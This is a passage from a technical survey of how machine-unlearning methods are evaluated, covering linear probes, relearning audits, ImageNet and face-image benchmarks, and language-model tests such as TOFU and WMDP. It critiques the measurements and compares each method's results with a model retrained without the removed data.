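| Random labelling, class means | 55.6 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 85.7 |
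| SalUn, class means | 60.4 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| NegGrad+, class means | 41.0 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 68.0 |
| SCRUB, class means | 40.6 | 55.6 | 35.0 | 58.3 | 33.8 | 60.7 |
| UNSIR, class means | 21.0 | 35.2 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 12.9 | 31.2 |

Even with the repair, random labelling and SalUn still recover more than the retrained control on CIFAR-10 and on ten CIFAR-100 classes, contrary to the paper's claim that its repaired methods consistently recover less. The repair doesn't help NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10, where its probe score was 67.1% without the repair and 68.0% with it.

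The repaired models also fail the simplest test. After random labelling with class means, the model still assigns the old label to four in five of the removed CIFAR-10 images. A developer could block that label afterwards, so the failure may not matter if the aim is to clean the features.

UNSIR with class means removes the most information about the class and lowers retain accuracy by about two points. On CIFAR-10, its probe score is 46 points below the control. The researchers count this as an improvement on retraining, which makes sense for a developer who wants the class to be hard to learn again. If the goal is to match retraining, the method removes far too much, because a network that had never trained on the class would have more useful features for it.

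### Why the controls differ between papers

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a probe on a ResNet18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class scored 45.1%, compared with 77.4% in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. Probes on the original models scored 98.2% and 94.0%, so the two papers' results differ mainly for the retrained control.

Both papers trained a new last layer on frozen features, using images of all ten classes. The first used stochastic gradient descent for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.001, while the second gives neither number. The first removed only airplanes. The second averaged its results over all ten classes and scored test images. The first paper's scores seem to come from training images, since its original ResNet18 labels 97% to 99% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, which is far too high for images it hadn't trained on. That paper's CIFAR-10 networks also started from weights trained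 on CIFAR-100.

Scoring the probe on images it has trained on should raise the control's score, and so should starting from CIFAR-100 weights. The choice of airplanes is unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points, because the second paper's control had a standard deviation of only 4.6 points between classes. The most likely remaining cause is the probe's training. Ten passes at a low learning rate may be enough for a class whose features already form a tight cluster, as airplanes do in the original model, but too few for a class with scattered features. Neither paper varied the length of training to test this.

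The two papers agree more closely when each score is compared with that paper's own control than when the raw scores are compared. SCRUB was 0.9 points above the control in the first paper and 2.6 below it in the second, while UNSIR was above the control in both, by 9.0 and 7.9 points. The agreement on UNSIR may be a coincidence, because it left the first paper's model with a retain accuracy of only 27.6%. Boundary Shrink was only 4 points above the first paper's control, but Selective Synaptic Dampening was 25 points above it, Amnesiac 30 and POUR-P 38. POUR-P is designed to remove a class from the features by projecting them, but the probe recovered more of the removed class after POUR-P than after any other method.

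A model can match the control on a probe and still have different features. *Erased, but Not Gone* also measured centred kernel alignment, which compares which images two models represent as similar and gives 1 for identical patterns. Pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on the removed class. SCRUB almost equalled the control on the probe but averaged only 0.52 against the retrained models, lower than the original model's 0.58.

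### Changing different weights

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) gives a third control, measured with a probe on ResNet18 features. The control scored 91.8% on one CIFAR-10 class and 87.4% on one CIFAR-100 class. SalUn scored higher on both, at 98.0% and 92.5%. The earlier probe put SalUn 7 points below the control on CIFAR-100, so whether it scores above or below the control on a single CIFAR-100 class depends on the probe. Scores near 90% are much higher than a ResNet18 usually reaches on CIFAR-100, so this probe may have been tested on an easier task, such as deciding whether a picture belongs to the removed class.

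Habbati and colleagues mainly asked whether SalUn's choice of weights matters. They compared updating the half of the weights that SalUn selects with updating a random half and with updating all of them, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. All three versions reached zero forget accuracy, and their probe scores differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

The weights SalUn selects have little to do with the removed class. The overlap between two selections is the number of weights they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random halves of the weights have an overlap of one third, because they share a quarter of all the weights and together cover three quarters. SalUn's selections for two different CIFAR-10 classes had an overlap of 0.397, and a selection for a removed class had an overlap of 0.395 with one computed from the retained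 images.

Habbati and colleagues attribute the similar results to the gradient being concentrated in the later layers. The last two of the network's four blocks and the last layer account for about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget-set loss on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. Any selection that includes enough of these weights therefore changes the same part of the network.

They tested this by freezing the fourth block and the last layer, so that unlearning could change only the earlier weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%. The probe scored 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.2% on CIFAR-100, within about a point of SalUn. This similarity weakens the explanation in the paper's title. The scores are more likely similar because all the versions trained on random labels.

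The location of the changes did affect the results of another test, which averages the features of five images of the removed class and counts how many other images of the class are close to that average. On CIFAR-100, this test recovered 59.0% of the images after the early-weights version and 25.5% after both SalUn and retraining, even though SalUn's probe score was 5 points above the control. An untrained network scored 22.4%.

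Unlearning can bring forget accuracy close to zero by changing only the last layer, or by freezing it and changing the earlier layers. In the second case, the features of the removed images shift so that the unchanged last layer gives them other labels. The drop in forget accuracy looks the same in both cases.

### Relearning from five images

A probe relies on many labelled images. *Erased, but Not Gone* used only five images of the removed class, trained the model on them and counted the passes until it labelled 90% of the class's test images correctly. Of ten models retrained without the removed class, airplanes, seven reached 90% after 44 to 48 passes, and they were then only 36% to 58% accurate on the retained classes. Models unlearned with Selective Synaptic Dampening relearned airplanes faster, in 25 to 35 passes, and lost less accuracy on the retained classes, where they stayed about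 80% accurate.

The results for other methods don't follow the probe scores. Amnesiac never reached 90% within the limit, although a probe recovered 74.7% of its removed images. SCRUB reached 90% in four or five passes, but retain accuracy was then 0%, so the model had learned to classify nearly every image as an airplane.

### Relearning without any images

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) examines whether someone could recover a removed class without any real images. The audit requires the unlearned model's weights and the identity of the removed class, and it uses synthetic features instead of images.

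1. The auditor draws random lists of numbers from a normal distribution, each as long as a real feature list, and runs them through the last layer to get a label and a confidence.
2. For each retained class, the auditor collects many lists that receive its label. The most confident ones keep the label and stand in for the class.
3. The least confident ones, which should lie near a boundary between classes, get the removed class's label.
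4. The auditor freezes the rest of the network and trains only the last layer on these synthetic examples.
5. Real test images then show whether the model recognises the removed class again.

The random lists needn't resemble real features. ResNet18's features are never negative, for example, while about half the numbers in a random list are. The paper proves a condition under which the audit can still help. Let $\mu_S$ be the average of the lists relabelled as the removed class and $\mu_E$ the average of the real features of that class. After one training step of size $\eta$ on the relabelled lists, the removed class's average lead over class $j$ on its own images changes by

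$$\Delta m_j = \eta\,(\mu_S^\top \mu_E + r_j)$$

where $r_j$ is a correction that depends on the model's probabilities for the synthetic lists. If the correction is small, the lead grows whenever the two averages point in broadly the same direction. The result covers a single step and leaves out the examples of retained classes. It also applies to a network that has never trained on the removed class, so successful relearning alone doesn't show memory.

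The Relearning Score combines the gain on the removed class with the loss on the others. Write $A_f$ and $A_r$ for forget and retain accuracy on test images as fractions, before and after the audit:

$$R_f = \max(0,\ A_f^{\text{after}} - A_f^{\text{before}}), \qquad R_r = 1 - \max(0,\ A_r^{\text{before}} - A_r^{\text{after}})$$

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{2 R_f R_r}{R_f + R_r}$$

For retrained CIFAR-100 models, the audit raised forget accuracy from 0% to an average of 46.7% and lowered retain accuracy from 80.2% to 72.6%. These averages give an $R_f$ of 0.467, an $R_r$ of 0.924 and a score of 0.62. Without any loss on the retained classes, the score would have been 0.64, so a loss of nearly eight points barely lowers it. Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to look at retain accuracy as well.

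To separate memory of the removed class from general features, the test subtracts the score of a model retrained without that class from the unlearned model's score. If the result is positive, more of the class can be recovered from the unlearned model than from the retrained one.

### Which methods exceed the control

The table gives the CIFAR-100 results for ResNet18 with one class removed. The accuracies are percentages averaged over ten classes. The last two columns give the highest Relearning Score and the highest excess score among those classes.

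| Model | Forget accuracy before | After the audit | Difference from control | Highest score | Highest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 0.0 | 46.7 | | 0.86 | |
| Bad Teacher | 0.0 | 97.1 | +50.4 | 0.99 | +0.58 |
| Boundary Shrink | 2.6 | 82.0 | +35.3 | 0.92 | +0.51 |
| Random labelling | 2.7 | 81.9 | +35.2 | 0.92 | +0.51 |
| L2UL | 0.3 | 77.7 | +31.0 | 0.95 | +0.54 |
| SCRUB | 1.0 | 75.0 | +28.3 | 0.89 | +0.43 |
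| NegGrad+ | 0.2 | 69.3 | +22.6 | 0.86 | +0.43 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.4 | 64.9 | +18.2 | 0.88 | +0.33 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 61.4 | +14.7 | 0.89 | +0.37 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 35.7 | −11.0 | 0.68 | +0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 33.5 | −13.2 | 0.80 | +0.25 |

Eight of the ten methods exceed the control on average, and SalUn and fine-tuning fall below it. The last column is positive for all ten because it shows only the most recoverable class. A method that matched the control on average but varied from class to class would also have a positive maximum, so the average is better evidence of whether a method leaves more of the removed class recoverable than retraining does.

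Bad Teacher's result is too high to be leftover knowledge alone, because the original models labelled only 79.6% of these images correctly and the audited ones label 97.1%. The audit gives the removed class's label to regions where the model is unsure, so it probably finds the removed images because Bad Teacher made the model unsure about them. Some of the gain may also come from applying the label too freely, since accuracy on the 9,900 retained test images fell by six points, or about 600 images.

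SalUn's result also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the audit recovered 80.9% of the removed images after SalUn, compared with 32.7% for the control. It recovered 96.2% after Bad Teacher and 95.2% after DELETE, but only 33.2% after SCRUB and 23.1% after NegGrad+. On the linear probe in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, SalUn also scored well above the CIFAR-10 control, SCRUB close to it and NegGrad+ below it. The two tests give different results for a single CIFAR-100 class, where random labelling and SCRUB are below the control on the probe but about 30 points above it in the audit. With labelled images, a probe can build the class from general features more easily than the audit can.

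SalUn's position also changes when the attack can use real images. For comparison, Dehghani and colleagues ran an existing attack that uses five real images of the removed class to rebuild its weights in the last layer. On CIFAR-100, this recovered 41.1% after SalUn, slightly more than the 39.6% after retraining, which was the control.

When Dehghani and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes at once, the audit recovered 52.6% of the removed images after SalUn, 60.5% after fine-tuning, and none from the retrained control. As with the linear probe, SalUn scored below the control when one class was removed and above it when ten were. However, this version of the audit relies on guessing which uncertain lists belong to which removed class, and the researchers describe it as more fragile. After DELETE removed five classes, the audit recovered 0%, while the attack with real images recovered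 39.0%. A score of zero, including the control's, can therefore mean that the audit failed to find a class that the features still separate.

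## Larger image sets and new tasks

Most of the results so far come from 32-by-32-pixel images and requests to remove one class. Experiments on larger image sets usually change several things at once, including the network, the number of classes to remove and the data the unlearning method may use. Some also change the request, for example by removing a person from a model that only predicts age.

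### Removing 100 ImageNet classes

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) ran the class-removal test on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed 100, 200 or 300 classes at once, mainly from a ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet18. Retraining without 100 classes took 78 hours.

The accuracy score uses four gaps between the unlearned and retrained models, in forget and retain accuracy on both training and test images. It subtracts each gap from one and multiplies the results. Fine-tuning had gaps of 9.9, 3.5, 10.5 and 0.4 points, so it scored 0.901 × 0.965 × 0.895 × 0.996 = 0.78. Random labelling and SalUn scored very high on CIFAR-10 but only 0.12 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

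The table shows test accuracy in percent after 100 random classes are removed. The last column shows centred kernel alignment with the retrained model, in percent, averaged over three other image collections. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forget image the retained label that the original model ranks highest. DUCK moves each forget image's features towards the centre of the nearest other class, and contrastive unlearning moves them towards the features of retained images.

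| Model | Retained classes | Removed classes | Alignment with retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 76.1 | 84.6 |
| Retrained reference | 75.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 76.9 | 1.0 | 86.9 |
| DUCK | 74.5 | 0.9 | 86.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0 | 10.5 | 82.2 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 73.3 | 2.2 | 79.2 |
| SCRUB | 65.7 | 1.1 | 61.8 |
| SalUn | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Random labelling | 13.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
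| Gradient ascent | 11.3 | 1.5 | 9.4 |

The rocket test's basic weakness remains at this scale. Blocking the 100 outputs in the original model would give a forget accuracy of zero and a retain accuracy of at least 76.5%, about as good as the best method here. The membership inference attack is no more informative, since it labeled 98% of the removed images as non-members after gradient ascent, even though that model could barely classify anything.

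The ranking was broadly similar on two newer networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, but SCRUB also collapsed on them. After fine-tuning, they still correctly labelled 56% and 66% of the test images from the removed classes. Both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, so their retrained references had probably trained on the removed classes too.

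### Why random labels fail on ImageNet

Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, give a cleaner comparison of scale because they removed a tenth of the classes from a ResNet-50 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. After random labelling, the model correctly classified 75.9% of test images from the retained classes on CIFAR-100, but only 9.0% on ImageNet. For SalUn, the figures were 75.5% and 35.9%. Neither method had really succeeded on CIFAR-100, where the models still correctly classified 19% and 24% of test images from the removed classes.

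The size of the dataset may not be the only cause. Kim and colleagues ran random labelling, SalUn and gradient ascent on the forget images alone, whereas SalUn usually also trains on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) tested all three with retained images, on a ResNet-50 that recognised 200 people from their faces. All three methods easily matched exact unlearning when removing one person. That request was also much smaller than the ImageNet one, covering only 0.5% of the classes.

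Pseudo-labelling also uses only the forget images, yet it didn't reduce accuracy on the retained classes. This is probably because the original model already gives the new label a relatively high probability, so small changes to the weights are enough. A random label usually has nothing to do with the picture, and fitting thousands of them requires larger changes.

### Testing the features on birds

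Kim and colleagues tested each network's features by freezing the network and running it on pictures from three other collections, including CUB, which covers 200 bird species. Without further training, they gave each test picture the most common label among the five labelled pictures with the most similar features.

The feature score multiplies one minus the average accuracy gap on these collections by the alignment with the retrained model. By that formula, the original model scores about 0.81 without any unlearning when the removed classes are random. Fine-tuning scores 0.81, pseudo-labelling 0.84 and DUCK 0.85, so even the best methods score only slightly higher than the original. Removing random classes changes the features too little for a sensitive test, because a network can learn similar features from many other ImageNet classes.

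Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the classes most similar to those in the new task. The table shows the percentage of bird pictures that each model's features identified correctly.

| Classes removed | Original | Retrained reference | Pseudo-labelling | DUCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 43.4 | 36.9 | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| 100 most similar to the birds | 43.4 | 23.9 | 37.3 | 33.6 |
| 300 most similar to the birds | 43.4 | 14.0 | 35.8 | 32.7 |

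After pseudo-labelling removed 300 classes, the model gave fewer than 1% of the removed test images their old label. But a linear probe on its features still identified 35.8% of the birds, compared with 14.0% for the model retrained on the same remaining classes. Most of that gap probably comes from training on the removed classes. The probe also revealed more leftover knowledge after whole CIFAR-100 superclasses were removed.

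The alignment scores are weaker evidence because unlearning starts from the original model's weights, while retraining starts from new random ones. Kim and colleagues emphasise that every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained model, but some of that difference would exist even if the unlearned and retrained models had learned the same things. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, even two retrained models fell short of perfect alignment, and the ImageNet results don't include a comparison between retrained models.

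Some of the apparent changes in ranking also come from the settings. Kim and colleagues tuned each method on random classes and reused those settings on classes similar to each other. When the removed classes were the 100 most similar to birds, test accuracy on the retained classes was 4% after SCRUB and 46% after contrastive unlearning. Lee and colleagues searched for new settings, and the figures rose to 64% and 73%. The earlier results therefore don't show that these methods inevitably fail when the removed classes are related.

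### Forgetting at several depths

*Erase at the Core* proposes a method of the same name that tries to change features throughout the network. It attaches small extra networks after the first three of ResNet-50's four stages and applies two losses at each of the four depths. One is the usual classification loss on retained images. The other is

$$L_{\text{CU}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,z_f \cdot z_r\,]$$

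where $z_f$ and $z_r$ are the features of a forget image and a retained image, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. Lowering this loss makes the forget images more similar to retained images on average. It treats all retained images alike, so it doesn't specifically push a removed dog breed towards other dogs, where a retrained network would probably put it.

After Lee and colleagues' method removed 100 random ImageNet classes, the model correctly labelled none of the test images from those classes and 73.8% of those from the retained classes, compared with 77.6% for a retrained model. They also estimated how much information about the removed labels remained in the model's features, on a scale where the retrained model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. Their method scored 0.05 and contrastive unlearning scored 0.40. When ten CIFAR-100 classes were removed, the scores were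 0.29 and 0.54.

The alignment scores suggest that the method overshoots. On the removed classes, the retrained model had an alignment of 86% with the original, while the unlearned model had only 39%. Lee and colleagues count this as a success because their overall score increases with distance from the original model. Applying their formula to the retrained model gives about 57. Their method scores 86, and even SalUn scores 60, although its model still labels 21% of the removed test images correctly and only 36% of the retained ones.

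A test on birds gave the opposite result. After Lee and colleagues removed the 100 classes most similar to birds, their model's features identified 45.5% of the bird pictures, compared with 43.0% for the original model and 22.8% for the retrained one. The removal should have made the task much harder. Contrastive unlearning scored 46.7% without the extra networks, so the loss that both methods use is a more likely cause than those networks.

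### Equal outputs can diverge after one update

Developers often train a model further after unlearning, and two models that give the same answers may respond differently to that training. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved this for the simple case where the features stay fixed and only the last layer changes. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$. One training step of size $\eta$ on image $x_i$ changes the output for another image $x_j$ by

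$$\Delta f(x_j) = -\eta\, g_i\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for $x_i$. The change depends on how much the features of the two images overlap. Two models can have equal outputs but different overlaps, and then the same training step affects them differently.

Suppose a retrained model gives two images the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its last layer has weights (1, 1). An unlearned model gives them the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its last layer has weights (1, 0.5). Both models output 1 for both images. A training step on the first image then adds 0.5 times that image's features to each model's last-layer weights. Both models now output 1.5 for the first image. For the second image, the retrained model still outputs 1, but the unlearned model outputs 1.3.

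The models agree after every such step only if the overlaps match for every pair of images. The result doesn't show that a mismatch matters in practice, because the size of the effect depends on the later training.

### When deletion adds a feature

Unlearning can require adding features to a model as well as removing or weakening them. Dolgova and colleagues constructed an example in which retraining without some of the data produces a feature that the original model never had.

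Each example in the artificial dataset has a label of plus or minus one and two clues to that label. The first is a single number that always has the same sign as the label, which makes it an easy shortcut. The second is the product of two other numbers. Its sign matches the label in the retain set and is reversed in the forget set.

Suppose the forget set is 5% of the data. The products have size 0.05 in the retain set and 0.95 in the forget set. Their average contributions, 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.95, are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Once the forget set is removed, the product becomes useful. In the small network that Dolgova and colleagues analysed, the weights for the product reinforce each other as they grow, so this feature eventually becomes much stronger than the shortcut.

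Random labelling doesn't reproduce that change. With a 5% forget set, the shortcut ends up 9.5 times as strong as the new feature, even if the method also trains on the retain set. Gradient ascent can reach the same balance of features as retraining, but it can take almost as long.

The forget set can be arbitrarily small in this construction, but the two contributions have to cancel exactly, so the proof doesn't show how often real deletions have this effect. Dolgova and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 networks lost features and gained new ones to a similar degree when retrained.

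### Transfer to flowers

For their main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues used a ViT-Tiny, a small Vision Transformer, and removed one CIFAR-100 class from each of the 20 superclasses, 20% of the training images in total. They then froze the features and trained a new last layer on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes.

In the table, "missing features" measures how much of the retrained models' main response patterns on flower pictures has no close match in the unlearned models. Zero means nothing is missing. The other columns are percentages, and the forget and retain accuracies are for training images. The Representation Unlearning method changes the features directly.

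| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Missing features | Flowers-102 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.000 | 90.3 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8 | 100.0 | 0.079 | 85.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.099 | 85.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 97.2 | 0.144 | 84.4 |
| SalUn | 0.9 | 94.9 | 0.134 | 80.4 |
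| Fine-tuning | 0.3 | 94.1 | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| AMUN | 2.1 | 93.7 | 0.151 | 78.0 |
| Random labelling | 0.4 | 93.3 | 0.160 | 75.5 |

Fine-tuning nearly matches retraining on forget accuracy but scores almost 11 points lower when transferred to flowers. Good transfer doesn't show that a model has forgotten, since the original model, before any unlearning, also scored 89.7% on flowers. Influence unlearning transfers best of the eight methods, but its model still labels every removed training image correctly.

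Dolgova and colleagues argue that missing features predict the loss on flowers. Retain accuracy predicts it at least as well here, since the methods rank in almost the same order on both measures. Methods that hurt the model's performance on its own training images also hurt its transfer. A developer could therefore have noticed much of the problem without comparing features.

Representation Unlearning is better evidence for Dolgova and colleagues' argument. It came closest to retraining on the standard accuracy measures, but its features on the removed images differed most from those of the retrained model. It also had one of the largest gaps from retraining when they trained a new last layer on the retain set and half of the forget set.

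They then tried to repair the models by adding the missing features. For SalUn, this recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a set of pet photographs, while adding random features didn't. But the random features were combinations of numbers that the SalUn model already had, so a linear last layer could learn nothing new from them. Since the missing features came from the retrained model, adding other features from that model would have been a fairer control.

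The ViT-Tiny had also been trained on ImageNet-21K before CIFAR-100, and "retraining" repeated only the CIFAR-100 stage. Much of its ability to recognise flowers probably came from the earlier training. Lee and colleagues left transfer out of their CIFAR-100 results because a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on those images scored about 5% or less on new tasks, even before unlearning. Transfer tests therefore need a network trained on a broader set of images than CIFAR-100.

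### Removing a person from an age classifier

The ImageNet experiments still remove complete output classes. *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (Choi and Na, 2023) instead presents two benchmarks that remove all the training photographs of certain people from models that don't predict identity. MUFAC has about 13,000 face images, collected in South Korea, with labels for eight age groups. MUCAC has 30,000 celebrity faces with labels for sex, age and smiling. Both use 128 by 128 pixel images and a ResNet18.

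Choi and Na measured forgetting by training an attack to use the model's loss on each photograph to distinguish the removed photographs from photographs of people the model had never trained on. An attack accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives percentages, and its NegGrad+ row shows results for the version that Choi and Na call Advanced NegGrad.

| Model | MUFAC test accuracy | MUFAC attack | MUCAC test accuracy | MUCAC attack |
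|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 55.7 |
| Retrained reference | 48.8 | 54.5 | 81.4 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.6 | 71.3 | 91.5 | 57.1 |
| UNSIR | 59.3 | 69.9 | 92.2 | 57.1 |
| SCRUB | 59.8 | 64.2 | 90.7 | 54.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 56.3 | 59.5 | 76.1 | 51.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5 | 54.9 | 41.9 | 53.6 |

Fine-tuning had almost no effect on the MUFAC attack, although it had nearly matched retraining when Khalil and colleagues removed trucks. The kind of unlearning request explains this difference better than scale does. In MUFAC, people still in the training data share age labels with those removed, so fine-tuning on them does little to change the model's predictions for the removed photographs.

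MUCAC is a weaker test. The attack was only 1.3 points more accurate on the original model than on the retrained one, so it detected little to forget. Choi and Na's combined score gives equal weight to test accuracy and to how close the attack's accuracy is to random guessing. On MUCAC, the original model scores 0.886 and the retrained model 0.863, so leaving the model unchanged scores higher than retraining it.

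Later researchers used the same benchmarks to test other methods and networks. *ViT-MUL* (2024) applied them to Vision Transformers, arguing that removing whole classes is unlike most real requests. *Attack and Reset for Unlearning* (2024) proposes resetting selected weights and reports that a version that picked the weights with a random mask beat the existing methods tested on MUFAC and was competitive on MUCAC. Beating those methods on MUFAC therefore did not require selecting weights carefully. Similarly, random selection worked as well as SalUn's in tests by Habbati and colleagues.

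The attack in the 2023 benchmarks covers only photographs that the model trained on, so it doesn't test how the model treats new pictures of the same person. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) tests a harder version of the request, using MUFAC and two sets of celebrity faces. Its benchmark sets aside photographs of each person before the original model is trained and makes the request with those. This resembles a case in which someone sends in a new photograph after the developer has deleted the originals. The method has to work out from that photograph how to change the model's treatment of the person's other pictures.

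## Removing knowledge from a language model

A language model writes text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It uses the same tokens for every subject, so no single output stands for a person or topic, and a developer can't remove either by blocking a label. Researchers test unlearning by asking the model questions about what it should have forgotten and what it should still know. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82% used fixed sets of forget and retain questions. Two of these sets, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers.

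### Forgetting invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers chose details such as birthplace and genre themselves, because in an early draft GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". They then fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions and answers. This raised the overlap between Llama-2's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1.

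TOFU's forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 invented authors. The retrained reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Producing it takes little compute because the pretraining data contained nothing about the invented authors, so only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Like the CIFAR tests, TOFU therefore has a complete forget set and a reference that is practical to train.

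An unlearned model should still answer questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues measure this with "model utility", the harmonic mean of nine scores, three for each group. Because the mean is harmonic, a single score near zero brings model utility close to zero.

To measure forgetting, they compute a truth ratio for each question $q$ about a removed author:

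$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the five $\hat a$ are wrong answers in the same form, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep long answers from scoring low because of their length. For example, if a question is about the genre of an author who writes historical fiction, and the length-adjusted probability is 0.6 for the correct genre and averages 0.15 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. The ratio should usually be closer to 1 for a model that was never trained on text about the author, because little in its training would make the correct answer more probable than the wrong ones. Using a paraphrase helps to detect when a model has lost the exact sentence but retains the fact.

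The evaluators then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the "forget quality" score, and a high value means that the test doesn't detect a difference between the two models.

A high score can also result from having too few questions. With two authors and 40 questions, the test misses gaps of up to about 0.30 at the usual 5% level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, it misses only gaps of up to about 0.10. A high score on the smallest forget set is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on the largest.

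None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked. When they tried to remove two authors from Llama-2, model utility held up but forget quality never rose above 0.01. With larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality but could no longer write sensibly, and one ended an answer by repeating the word "running".

Later methods score much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting two authors, with almost no loss of utility. But it reports each method's results from the training pass with the highest forget quality, which makes the scores look better than if the pass had been fixed in advance. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) says that information leaking from GPT-4's text may prevent an exact match with the reference.

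### Forgetting hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests whether a model has lost knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to the most dangerous material and left out anything they considered sensitive.

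The goal is to lower the model's accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing, while preserving its scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10. There is no retrained model to compare against. The unlearning method trains on research papers and passages from a code-sharing site that cover similar subjects, not on the questions used to measure forgetting.

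The paper's own method, CUT, changes the model's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. Let $M_0(x)$ be the original model's activations at one layer for text $x$, and $M(x)$ those of the model during unlearning. The method computes a direction $h$ by subtracting the activations for a prompt that calls the model an expert from those for a prompt that calls it a novice. It then minimises

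$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h)\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\big\|^2$$

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text $x_f$ towards those of a novice. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text $x_r$, taken from Wikipedia, close to their original values. The constant $c$ sets the size of the push, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

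Li and colleagues removed knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They compared CUT with two methods from the image tests. All figures except those for MT-Bench are percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
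| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |

Selective Synaptic Dampening lowered general knowledge by 17 points and knowledge of hazardous biology by only 10. A language model may have few weights that are specific to a subject as broad as biology. Li and colleagues searched for good settings for each method, but they were also promoting a method of their own.

They kept 122 especially sensitive biology questions private and tested the models on those too. The models' accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the forgetting wasn't limited to the published test. This comes closer to testing general forgetting than most of the image experiments do.

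Accuracy near 25% may be too low by the retraining standard, because a model that had never read the hazardous papers would still know ordinary biology and could probably rule out some wrong options. The same problem affects the paper's linear probe, which recovered answers only slightly better than guessing. In the image tests, probes on retrained networks often did well because of general features. Without a retrained language model for comparison, nobody can tell whether a probe score near chance means the model forgot exactly what it should have or too much.

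### Answers without a fixed label

Even without a label to block, a developer can get a near-perfect score with a simple filter. Thaker and colleagues searched each TOFU question and answer for the full name of a removed author and replaced the answer with a refusal whenever a name appeared. The filter refused every question about the removed authors for the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% for the largest, and it never blocked a question it should have allowed. Like blocking the rocket logit in an image classifier, the filter left the model itself unchanged.

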